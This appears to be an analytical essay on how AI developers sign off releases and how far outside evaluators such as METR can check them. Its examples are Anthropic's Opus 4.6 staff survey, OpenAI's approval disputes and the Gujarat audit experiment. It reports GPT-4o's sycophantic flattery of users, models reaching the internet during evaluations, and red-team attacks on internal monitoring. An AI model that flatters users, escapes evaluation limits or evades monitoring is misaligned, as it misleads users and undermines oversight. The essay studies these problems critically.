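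These studies show more clearly than the case histories that displacement is real, because their groups differed only in whether someone or something else was also checking. They are weaker evidence of how large the effect would be in a decision to release an AI system. The circuit-board study was small and took place in a laboratory, where participants knew that researchers were observing them and faced no consequences for missing a defect. A release manager who might lose their job could be more careful. But release managers also face deadlines, and a senior colleague's signature may do more than a robot's marks to discourage further checking.

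### A vendor's figures and a hospital's own

Hospitals often rely on a software company's test results when they adopt a predictive model, and some researchers have measured what hospitals would find by checking locally. Epic, which sells medical-records software to many US hospitals, offered them a model that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals used it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reports a test of the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital in 2018 and 2019.

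Epic's documents had reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model, but the figure at Michigan was 0.63. This standard measure is the chance that the model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

At the alert threshold the researchers chose, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 hospital stays in which patients had sepsis, or 67%. It still raised alerts in 18% of all stays, and only about one alert in eight was for a patient with sepsis. A hospital that relied on Epic's figures would have expected much better performance.

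Part of the gap may come from differences in how the two sides defined sepsis. Epic also objected that the study left out the tuning hospitals need to do before using the model. Tuning the alert level would change the number of missed cases and false alarms, but not the area under the curve, which doesn't depend on that level. The objection also depends on hospitals testing the model on their own patients. Epic revised the model in 2022, so these results describe an older version.

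A later survey, described in *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025), covered 2,425 hospitals in 2023. About 65% of them used predictive models. Of those, 61% reported testing the models' accuracy on data from their own health system, and 44% reported testing them for bias.

Hospitals that were better off financially or had built their own models were more likely to run local tests, which suggests that many of the others lacked the staff or money. A small hospital without a statistician might not test a model even if it distrusted the vendor. The vendor's figures could still matter, because a hospital that couldn't run its own test might not have adopted the model without them. The Michigan result shows that a vendor's figures can be badly wrong for a particular hospital, and the survey shows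 that many hospitals wouldn't find out. Neither establishes that hospitals skipped testing because of the vendor's assurance.

### When the developer finds its own mistake

People who favour the developer's own sign-off can reasonably reply that, in the Anthropic cases, the company discovered that its models had reached the internet by reviewing its own records. It also disclosed the missing classifiers and lowered its opinion of its own earlier safety report, which few companies do. thezvi had expected a set of mistakes at least as bad, but had not expected Anthropic to reveal them all. Anthropic says it disclosed them partly so that other developers would look for the same gaps.

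Anthropic can also act quickly once it knows about a problem. In April 2026, someone outside the company reported that a few contractors had obtained a key that let them use models beyond their assigned work. This incident was separate from the missing classifiers but happened on the same platforms. The contractors had been able to use Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, for about two weeks. The Next Web reports that Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of hearing about it.

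The weak point seems to be noticing a problem in the first place. An outside tip revealed the contractors' unauthorised access. Anthropic searched for internet access in its evaluations after OpenAI's disclosure, and found the fourth incident while preparing material for METR. Casar's letter argues that nothing suggests Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. That goes a little far, since the company might have started a similar search later for another reason. But someone outside Anthropic prompted all three discoveries. This supports both a fixed schedule of checks, which the developer could run itself, and outside reviews that make it gather its records.

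Finding a fault also doesn't guarantee that anyone will fix it before publication. Anthropic gave a Claude model access to internal messages, documents and code and asked it to compare them with a draft of the August report. In 24 minutes the model produced several criticisms, including that one section was "more reassuring than the full record supports". Anthropic called the criticisms fair and printed them. It said that some would have been worth addressing in more detail if it had had more time, but it went ahead with the report. Printing the criticisms helped readers, but they still had to judge for themselves how much to discount the report's reassurances.

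Anthropic's openness also makes it hard to compare developers. The Next Web notes that no rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards. Other developers may have had no such gaps, found some without disclosing them, or never looked. A regulator who judged companies by how many faults they disclosed would penalise the ones that check most carefully and give the others a reason not to re-examine their own sign-offs.

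## How much should a colleague's assurance count?

Anyone releasing an AI system has to take colleagues' word for most things. A manager who demanded documents for every statement would never finish, and most of the documents would only confirm what the colleague had said. How far to rely on an assurance depends partly on what it is about. "The safety panel approved this" describes an event that someone can look up, but "This model can't automate our research" is a judgement, and there may be no record that would settle it.

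### Claims that someone approved a release

In December 2022 OpenAI's board reportedly heard that a safety panel had approved several features of GPT-4, which the company released the following March. Helen Toner, a director, asked for the documents and found that the panel had not approved some of the features.

Toner didn't need to understand GPT-4 or accuse anyone of lying to ask this. Someone could have made the error innocently, by assuming that a pending approval would come through, or by hearing that the panel had approved one feature and thinking it had approved all of them. The documents would show that approvals were missing, whatever the reason for the error.

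The board had some reason to be cautious at the time, because ChatGPT had come out only weeks before. Shivon Zilis, a former director, later testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about the release "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Zilis was not a neutral witness, because she works for a company owned by Elon Musk, is the mother of four of his children, and gave this evidence in his lawsuit against OpenAI.

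Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, described a similar episode in a recorded deposition that the court heard in the same lawsuit in May 2026. *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports her account that Sam Altman told her the legal department had cleared a new model to skip the deployment safety board, an internal panel that reviewed models before release. Murati then asked Jason Kwon, the general counsel at the time, and his account didn't match Altman's. *Sam Altman vs Elon Musk* (Ratnam, 2026) also reports this mismatch. Murati sent the model to the board.

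When a lawyer asked Murati whether, as she understood it, Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "no". Her sworn answer is evidence that the two accounts differed and that she didn't believe Altman's. It is weaker evidence that he lied, since he could have misunderstood a lawyer or spoken to someone other than Kwon.

Murati also complained of Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". But she said her criticism was entirely about management, and she told the court she had wanted him to stay as chief executive when the board removed him in November 2023. She has since co-founded an AI company that competes with OpenAI.

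Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reports that OpenAI argued the lawsuit was mainly an attempt to undermine a competitor of Musk's company xAI. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports that Altman testified Musk had wanted to profit from OpenAI and control it. OpenAI's lawyers also got one witness to say, as a "speculative opinion", that OpenAI's approach to safety was better than xAI's. These are good reasons to be wary of Musk's case as a whole, but they have little bearing on what Altman told Murati about the legal department, since Musk was not part of that conversation.

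Murati was right to ask Kwon even if Altman had made an honest mistake. If Kwon had confirmed the exemption, Murati would have lost very little time. If she had accepted Altman's claim without asking and it was wrong, the model would have skipped its review, and nobody later in the process would have had a particular reason to notice. A claim that a check is unnecessary therefore needs more scrutiny than most. Lawyers can also say only whether the company's rules require a review, not whether the model is safe without one.

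It would help to ask a precise question and get the answer in writing. "Did you decide that this version need not go to the safety board, and under which rule?" is much harder to answer loosely than "Is legal happy?" A written answer records what someone claimed and when, so a second person can check it without relying on anyone's memory. It can still be untrue or misleading, and SABIS's letter to TSB did mislead people.

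Doubtful assurances can also damage trust in later ones. When OpenAI's board removed Altman, it said that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* lists GPT-4's deployment in India as one of the red flags behind that decision. Altman returned within days. OpenAI's present approval procedure came after these events, but it also depends on accurate briefings.

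### Second-hand reports and fear of objecting

Altman told Murati what he presented as the lawyers' view, so she heard it second-hand. TSB's directors heard about the suppliers third-hand. Each person in such a chain might misremember, leave something out or report "nearly done" as "done".

We can estimate the effect using the invented example of the 1,000 systems, 80% of which are ready. Suppose a tester describes 95% of ready systems and 10% of unready ones as ready, the same rates as for the direct check. Suppose also that 20% of the time, each person who passes on the verdict says "ready" regardless of what they heard. The last row of the table covers a different problem, in which the tester finds faults just as well but reports only one in three.

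| Who says the system is ready | How often, if it is ready | How often, if it isn't | Chance that it is ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tester | 95% | 10% | 97% |
| Someone who heard it from the tester | 96% | 28% | 93% |
| Someone who heard it from that person | 97% | 42% | 90% |
| A tester who is afraid to object | 98% | 70% | 85% |

With these figures, fear weakens an assurance more than two rounds of hearsay do, and it is harder to fix. Murati could remove one round of hearsay by asking Kwon directly, but a manager who directly asks a frightened tester will still hear that everything is fine.

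A dispute at OpenAI shows how safety staff might become afraid to raise concerns. In October 2026 the company fired three safety researchers for what it called a "breach of trust". Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the researchers accuse OpenAI of removing them because it put its corporate interests before safety. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* reports that they also claim the dismissals will make safety staff afraid to speak up.

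Outsiders can't easily tell who is right about the reasons, but the effect on colleagues depends on what they believe happened. If OpenAI had good grounds but many of its staff think otherwise, some may still keep quiet about problems with the next model, so their silence will be weaker evidence that they found none. A company in this position could let testers report privately to someone outside the product team, or publish how often objections have delayed a release.

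### Sixteen opinions about Claude Opus 4.6

Asking someone closer to the facts works well for checking whether a panel approved something. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic addressed the harder question of whether Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, could do the work of the company's researchers. Anthropic worries that AI that automates research could speed up progress enough to upset the balance of power between countries, or to let AI systems with dangerous goals cause catastrophic harm.

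Anthropic's usual tests were no longer much help. The model scored at or near the maximum on most tasks in one internal set of research tasks. On another set it scored 0.613, just above a cut-off of 0.6 that the tests' designer had chosen by judgement. A score below the cut-off would have let Anthropic rule out that the model was equivalent to an entry-level researcher. The actual score didn't prove that the model was equivalent, but Anthropic could no longer use this test to show that it wasn't.

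Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. It asked them whether the model had a better than 50% chance of becoming a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given improved tools. Anthropic reported that none of them thought so. Staff said the model couldn't manage ambiguous, week-long tasks on its own and didn't know enough about the organisation to set priorities.

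It was reasonable to ask these people because they had used the model and knew what an entry-level researcher at Anthropic does all day, which an outsider might not know. Anthropic also deliberately included people in infrastructure and maintenance. However, some of their experience was with earlier versions of the model.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May 2026, draws on the survey questions and other unpublished material from Anthropic, which at the time could veto publication. The reviewers agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but did not agree that Anthropic's evidence established this.

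Their most serious criticism of the survey was that its lowest answer, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", did not distinguish a 1% chance from a 49% chance. If all 16 respondents had thought the chance was 40%, Anthropic could have reported the same result, even though a 40% chance would not support a verdict of "very low" risk.

At first, only 11 of the 16 chose that answer. Anthropic messaged the other five directly and reported that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Clearing up misunderstandings is sensible, but Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk, so it could correct mistakes in only one direction.

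An invented example shows the bias. Suppose 4 of the 16 really expect the model to reach the threshold, and a quarter of each group misreads the question. By mistake, one of the four then gives the low answer and three of the other twelve give the high answer, so there are six high answers. If the company contacts only those six, it corrects three mistakes but misses the fourth, and counts three believers instead of the four it would have found by contacting everyone.

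METR also worried that people might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey. It saw only summaries of the exchanges, but found no reason in them to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard. It rated the problem as minor.

One of the five never directly answered the question, even after Anthropic contacted them. Anthropic told the reviewers that this person "was clearly answering something different", yet its public summary still covered all 16 participants. METR objected that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no. It suggested that a more accurate summary would say that 15 people put the chance below 50% after follow-up and one did not directly answer. METR expected Anthropic to correct the summary, and wrote a second version of its review to reflect the change.

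The survey's wording also leaned towards a reassuring result. It was titled "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", ASL-4 being a stricter level of safeguards that Anthropic might have to apply. The introduction was fairly neutral, describing staff's answers as a main input on ruling that level "out or in". But the label above the most important question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months", so respondents could tell what answer the company expected.

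Even with perfect wording, the staff might have been wrong. METR's randomised trials of how AI affects programmers' work have led it to doubt that people can judge the effect accurately. In its 2025 trial, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed afterwards that the tools had made them about 20% faster. First-hand experience usually makes a witness more credible, but it helps less when the witness has to make a forecast or estimate something nobody has timed.

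METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion largely because of other evidence. It had tested the model itself, and in months of public use nobody had credibly reported that Opus 4.6 was automating a risky field of research. METR would probably have disagreed if it had relied on the original report alone.

A weak method matters mostly for later models, because its weakness shows only when a model gets close to the threshold. When a model is well short of it, weak and strong methods both give the right answer, and the company may conclude that the weak one works. METR therefore suggested adding an option such as "<1% chance" to the survey or letting people enter any percentage. It also recommended surveying more people, wording the questions neutrally and describing how long each person had used the model. It wanted Anthropic to report other early signs, such as how much it was spending on AI research.

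The reviewers also thought the survey's question was too narrow. Anthropic had asked whether the model could replace a researcher, but research might speed up enormously even if no researcher were replaced. AI could write the code, run the experiments and analyse the results while humans still chose the direction.

### The next risk report

In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic described the gain in research speed from AI as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain. In it, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under two and thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. Using the company's private figures, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speed-up by a factor of 1.97.

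"Not yet by a factor of 2" is literally true of 1.97, but a reader would probably imagine a lower number. The public statement omitted the uncertainty in the private one, a kind of loss Hill calls qualification attrition.

In May, METR's reviewers agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought the evidence for that conclusion was poor. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, the reviewers again agreed that the risk was low, this time from the models Anthropic had on 15 July. But they also doubted one of Anthropic's conclusions, because they thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

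The assessment behind this review also included staff estimates of their own productivity. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR collected informal polls and interviews in which people using the best internal model reported being, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models had been improving at about 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8.

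Both figures could be accurate, because they measure different things. A researcher who writes code 12 times faster may still have to wait just as long for an experiment to finish. But anyone who heard only the staff's estimates could badly overestimate how much faster the company was moving. METR called the self-reports "challenging to interpret", in a passage Zvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR treated them as consistent with a doubling in the pace of progress and used benchmark scores to estimate the size of the effect. That seems a better use of staff opinion than the February report's, because other evidence could reveal the staff's mistakes.

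Readers outside the company are now in much the same position as a manager who reads in a chat message that "security are happy with it". METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the details could help other developers go faster, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports. METR's assurance should still count for more than the chat message, because METR examined the data itself and told readers where the gaps were.

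### When testers feel that something is off

A colleague's doubt can be much more informative than their assurance, because people have little reason to invent doubts shortly before a launch. In April 2025 OpenAI was preparing an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The automated tests looked good, and users who tried the update in a small trial seemed to like it, but some of OpenAI's expert testers felt the model's behaviour was "slightly off". The company relied on the good results and released the update on 25 April.

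The new version turned out to be sycophantic, meaning it flattered people and endorsed what they said even when it shouldn't have. It might encourage an angry or impulsive decision, for example. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later and afterwards acknowledged that releasing it had been a mistake.

The trial accurately measured whether people liked the answers, but people often like flattery, at least for a while. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy among its checks before release. Running the trial on ten times as many users would have made the result more precise but would not have helped reveal the sycophancy. The testers had talked to the model at length and were uneasy about its behaviour, which is where the fault was.

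The testers' doubt was hard to act on because "slightly off" doesn't identify the fault or how serious it is. OpenAI could have asked them which conversations had bothered them and what the old version would have replied. If someone had suggested flattery, OpenAI could have tested for it quickly. For example, if the old version flattered users in 5% of conversations and the new one in 15%, comparing 200 conversations from each would reveal the difference more than 90% of the time.

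This case became well known because the testers were right, and hardly anyone writes about the updates that felt odd and caused no trouble, so it doesn't show that testers' instincts are usually right. Suppose that 5% of updates have a serious behavioural fault, and that testers feel uneasy about 60% of those and 10% of the rest. Out of 1,000 updates, they would feel uneasy about 30 faulty ones and 95 sound ones, so about three-quarters of their doubts would be false alarms.

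Even so, a doubt would raise the chance of a serious fault from 5% to 24%. That easily justifies a few days' delay for an update that will reach a very large number of people, but it doesn't justify abandoning the update. A developer that recorded its testers' doubts and what happened after each release could replace these invented figures with real ones and learn whose doubts to take most seriously.

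OpenAI wrote afterwards that it would give more weight to hands-on testing and would be willing to block a launch over a model's behaviour even when the numbers looked good. This is sensible, but it doesn't settle what to do when the numbers conflict with testers' judgment.

Test results and staff opinions also conflicted over Opus 4.6. A test score had exceeded the threshold below which Anthropic could rule out a dangerous capability, and the company relied on the opinions of its staff. With GPT-4o, the staff had doubts and OpenAI relied on the test results. Each company relied on the evidence that favoured release. Two cases can't establish a habit, and METR agrees with Anthropic's conclusion about Opus 4.6. But a company that chooses between test results and staff opinions only after seeing both can nearly always find support for a release. It could avoid this by deciding before the tests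 begin which results, and whose objections, will be enough to stop a release.

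## Does it matter who appoints, pays and can silence the checker?

A developer that can choose which evidence to rely on can usually also choose who checks its work. The best evidence on whether this matters comes from a two-year experiment on 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013).

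### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996 Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to submit an environmental audit every year. An auditor visits three times, measures pollutants in the plant's air and water, and sends a report to the plant and the state regulator. Under the old system, each plant hired and paid its own auditor. The written rules seemed strict. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose certification.

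In practice, plants could shop around for a lenient auditor. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, but the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost about 40,000. At those prices, many auditors can't have taken all the measurements. The regulator trusted the reports so little that it barely reviewed them.

The researchers and the regulator randomly put about half of the plants under a new system, with four changes:

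- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
- Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover an honest audit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the colleges' readings got 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

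The colleges also visited a sample of plants still under the old system, where 29% of auditors' readings falsely showed pollution within the legal limit. Many of these were just below the limit, presumably because they would attract less attention than very clean readings. The new system cut false readings by 23 percentage points, or 80%.

If half of all readings really exceeded the limit, and auditors passed every reading that didn't, they would have passed 58% of the excessive readings under the old system and about 12% under the new one. A clean reading would have raised the chance that the plant complied from 50% to 63% under the old system, and to 89% under the new one. The 58% and 12% pass rates are close to those in the invented example of the 1,000 AI systems, where the signatory approved 60% of unready systems and the direct check passed 10%.

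Nine audit firms worked under both systems at once in the first year, and 15 did in the second. These firms reported more truthfully under the new system, so the improvement didn't come from hiring more honest auditors. Pollution also fell by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties.

The researchers introduced the changes together, so they can't say how much each one contributed, although they found some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy bonuses helped. They also argue that the changes depend on one another. Without repeat visits, an auditor could take both the higher fee and a bribe. Repeat visits alone would achieve little if auditors still needed a reputation for leniency to be rehired.

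### What carries over to AI

Rules about qualifications and conduct don't protect an audit if the client chooses and pays the auditor. This finding seems the most likely to carry over to AI. Illinois's ban on financial ties between auditors and developers may therefore achieve little, since the developer still hires the auditor.

Credit ratings offer some support for this outside Gujarat. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the first agency seemed to have more business at stake.

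Other parts of the experiment would be harder to copy. A second team can measure the same pollutant at the same outlet ten days later, but evaluators have no agreed way to measure most dangers from AI. They could rerun the same tests and still disagree about whether those were the right ones. Random assignment also needs enough auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year, and NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that only a few dozen organisations in the world evaluate AI. Gujarat's regulator could also close a plant or cut off its electricity, which gave plants a reason to respond to honest audits.

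AI evaluators also depend on developers somewhat differently, because a developer controls access to the model and can therefore put pressure even on an evaluator who takes no fee. For example, OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, five business days with Astra before release. SecureBio reduced the scope of its tests and ended up with four days. According to NPR, the voluntary standard under which SecureBio disclosed this says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days.

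### Vetoes and redactions

When METR reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, Anthropic could redact sensitive information or veto the whole review. It did neither, even though METR criticised Anthropic's staff survey at length. Anthropic also let METR say publicly throughout that a review was under way. This made the veto less dangerous, because people would have asked questions if no review had appeared. METR still wants future agreements to allow redactions but not a veto.

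A veto does the most harm when outsiders don't know how many reviews a company has commissioned. In the invented example, the direct check passes 10% of unready systems, and one pass raises the chance of readiness to about 97%. Suppose a company secretly hires ten evaluators, each as good as that check and all judging independently, and publishes only the most favourable report. About 65% of unready systems would get at least one pass. Even if every evaluator were honest, a published pass would then raise the chance of readiness only to about 86%, which is no better than the weak signature.

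In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. But Reuters reports, citing two people familiar with the talks, that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. They feared that evaluators working inside their offices would take trade secrets to rivals. One proposal was for company employees to watch the evaluators work. Another was to bar evaluators from working at two companies at once, which would reduce leaks but make the evaluators more dependent on a single developer.

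By 8 October Anthropic appeared to have changed its position in some of these talks. It told Reuters that the account of it seeking significant control didn't accurately describe all its discussions.

A week later, Anthropic announced its terms for METR. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company computers, office space and access to internal tools broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic's staff can talk to the six as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk, except about customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture details. According to Infobae, Anthropic gave up its veto and can require redactions only in narrow categories defined in advance.

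The arrangement is the top of three tiers. In the lowest, organisations such as SecureBio carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without permission. The top tier adds access like an employee's, and so far only METR has reached it.

Anthropic told Reuters that it reserves the right to approve reports from new evaluators while they learn how its models work and build a relationship with it. This may prevent some badly mistaken reports, but it also means that new evaluators must stay on good terms with Anthropic before they can publish freely. They are probably the people most likely to question assumptions that Anthropic and METR have come to share.

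The table compares the terms that the companies and METR have described.

| Arrangement | What the company can do to the report | What the evaluator can tell readers |
|---|---|---|
| METR's review of Anthropic's February risk report | Redact or veto it | That a review is under way; whether Anthropic redacted anything |
| METR's November study of research speed at Anthropic | Redact anything | Its level of access; whether its findings depend on redacted evidence |
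| METR's embedded team at Anthropic | Require redactions in defined categories | Whether it thinks the redactions were justified |
| New evaluators at Anthropic | Comment on it and approve it | What Anthropic approves |
| Evaluators at OpenAI, under its stated practice | Redact confidential information | Whether OpenAI made major redactions |

Anthropic had broad redaction rights over the November study, which began before the embedded arrangement and is separate from it. Zvi notes that METR submitted about 100 pages. After Anthropic's redactions, METR warned that the public has to trust its judgement more than is ideal, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). But Anthropic didn't stop METR from contradicting it. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's finding that Anthropic's public August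 report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

OpenAI says it doesn't seek approval rights over the full text of evaluators' reports. It wants both sides to agree on scope and access before testing begins, and it wants evaluators to disclose their methods and conflicts of interest. Reuters saw a contract between an AI company and an evaluator that bars the evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. What an evaluator can publish under such a contract depends on what counts as confidential. Details of how a company trained a model, for instance, might be both a trade secret and evidence that the model is dangerous.

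A company can also influence a report without a veto. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI, investigated the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI. They changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report in response to OpenAI's comments. OpenAI redacted non-public information, and the investigators said that nothing else important to their conclusions was missing. But they admitted that their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report were affected by a worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. Gujarat's old auditors were in a similar position because they needed plants to hire them again, though METR and Redwood told their readers about this influence.

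### Employees who talk to evaluators

Two of the three safety researchers OpenAI fired in October 2026 had links to outside evaluators. OpenAI said, in a statement quoted by CBS News, that a thorough investigation had found that all three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, deny dealing with outsiders beyond what their jobs required.

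Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, reports that Korbak had been a point of contact for one of the evaluators investigating the Hugging Face incident. According to Balesni, the explanation was that OpenAI had lost trust in an employee who was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". Wang's account, which doesn't involve evaluators, is that an IT error left an executive's email accessible, and that Wang opened it by accident and reported it within minutes.

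Koch helps whistleblowers and argues against self-regulation, so the commentary isn't neutral. According to the commentary, OpenAI offered no further evidence when it repeated its accusation.

Whether or not the researchers broke a reasonable rule, evaluators have reason to worry, because they rely on employees to tell them which records exist and which matter. METR and Redwood planned to spend two days at OpenAI but needed six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. Outsiders often don't know what to ask, and employees who think a helpful answer could get them fired may answer only what they are asked.

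A developer can reduce this fear by writing down what staff may tell a named evaluator. Anthropic's October terms do this for METR by listing what employees can't share. In September more than 200 researchers signed a public letter asking that evaluators have, at minimum, protection from retaliation, broad access and control over findings.

### Who pays

METR tries to avoid the conflict in Gujarat's old system by refusing fees. Beth Barnes, its founder, writes that it has not accepted payment from frontier AI companies for running evaluations. METR relies mainly on donations and won't take them from employees of frontier AI companies, but it does accept significant free use of the companies' models.

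Refusing fees is expensive for METR because it competes for staff with the companies whose fees it refuses. So far, donors have made up for the lost income. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) reports that it received about $17 million from one collaborative fund in 2024, and its *Updates* reports around $71 million in commitments raised in the six months to August 2026. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a level 2 audit costs $1 million or more, so $71 million would pay for at most about 70 audits, even if METR spent it on nothing else.

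Donations don't remove every tie to the companies. METR has disclosed, NPR reports, that free computing and access to unreleased models give it an incentive to stay on good terms with developers. It also shares a research centre with some of the developers' staff, and some people on one of its projects had close personal relationships with AI company employees. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have crossed paths during their careers. Disclosing these ties helps readers, but they still have to guess how much the ties affected the result.

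Commercial evaluators can have larger conflicts. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture has a separate agreement with Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to businesses. Neither company's press release acknowledged the potential conflict. Faculty's staff may be scrupulous, but a harsh report could create problems for their colleagues elsewhere in Accenture.

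Under a system like Gujarat's, developers would pay into a central fund, and someone else would choose the evaluator and set the fee. METR has only part of this protection, since it doesn't need Anthropic's money but does need its invitation. A regulator or the proposed industry standards body could assign evaluators instead, but this would be little improvement unless the evaluators also had a right to the access they needed.

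### Sign-off authorities inside a company

A company that gives someone the power to refuse a release faces much the same problems. That person's independence depends on who appoints them, whether they see the raw evidence and whether they have ever refused one.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* identifies an earlier holder of the post, Jared Kaplan, as a co-founder and the chief scientist. A co-founder understands the models and can stand up to a chief executive more easily than a middle manager could. This arrangement also separates the sign-off from the product team, but a co-founder still has a strong interest in the company's success, particularly while it prepares to sell shares to the public.

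Someone with the power to refuse also needs to see what they are approving. Carlos Abarca could have refused to sign TSB's attestation, but he relied on a letter. Claude, by contrast, had a great deal of raw evidence when it reviewed the August risk report, but no independence. According to The Next Web, its review opened by stating the conflict of interest. Its criticisms were still useful, but Anthropic decided what to do about them.

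Internal criticism is harder to ignore when an outsider has seen it. For an earlier report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic gave METR a draft of its internal stress-testing review and five passages it had redacted from the public version (METR, 2026).

A record of refusals takes time to build up. In the invented example, a signatory as careful as the direct check would refuse 22% of all systems, and the weak signatory about 10%. The chance of approving 20 releases in a row would be less than 1% for the careful signatory and about 13% for the weak one. A long run of approvals should therefore make people suspect that the signatory is weak, unless product teams have learned to bring only finished systems to a strict one. To tell which explanation is right, a company would have to record the systems it sent back or delayed as well as its formal refusals. OpenAI's decision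 to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra doesn't show whether anyone had to overrule management.

### Resident examiners

Defenders of the developer's own sign-off can fairly object that outside evaluators know less than the developer. During METR's November study, its view of what might slow Anthropic's progress changed several times as it received more detailed information. A less persistent evaluator could have stopped earlier and published a different conclusion in good faith.

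Short periods of work inside a company have already been useful. In March 2026 METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring, and in October it reported a similar exercise with Redwood at OpenAI. The testers found several new vulnerabilities each time.

Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which regulators station resident examiners inside the largest banks. These examiners see the bank's work up close but don't work for the bank. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects that large banks get whole teams with rotating staff and decades of established process. He expects METR's six people to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, though he would still rather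 have them there than not.

Adding evaluators is easier than changing how they are appointed. A regulator sends examiners into a bank whether or not the bank wants them, whereas METR is at Anthropic by invitation. A company that can decline to renew an arrangement has some leverage over the evaluator, even without a veto.

Working closely with a company can also make an evaluator more sympathetic to it. Duflo and colleagues cite psychologists who doubt that auditors can stay impartial once deeply involved in a client's interests. The Gujarat results are more encouraging, because the same audit firms reported more truthfully when their incentives changed. Rotating evaluators would help too, though each new one would need time to learn how the company works.

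Developers' fear of leaks limits how many people they will let in. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, and Anthropic's agreement isolates the embedded team's work from the rest of METR. The fear has some basis. Attackers stole a METR access key for public models earlier in 2026, although METR believes they got no sensitive information. But isolation also prevents the team's six members from asking most of their colleagues for a second opinion.

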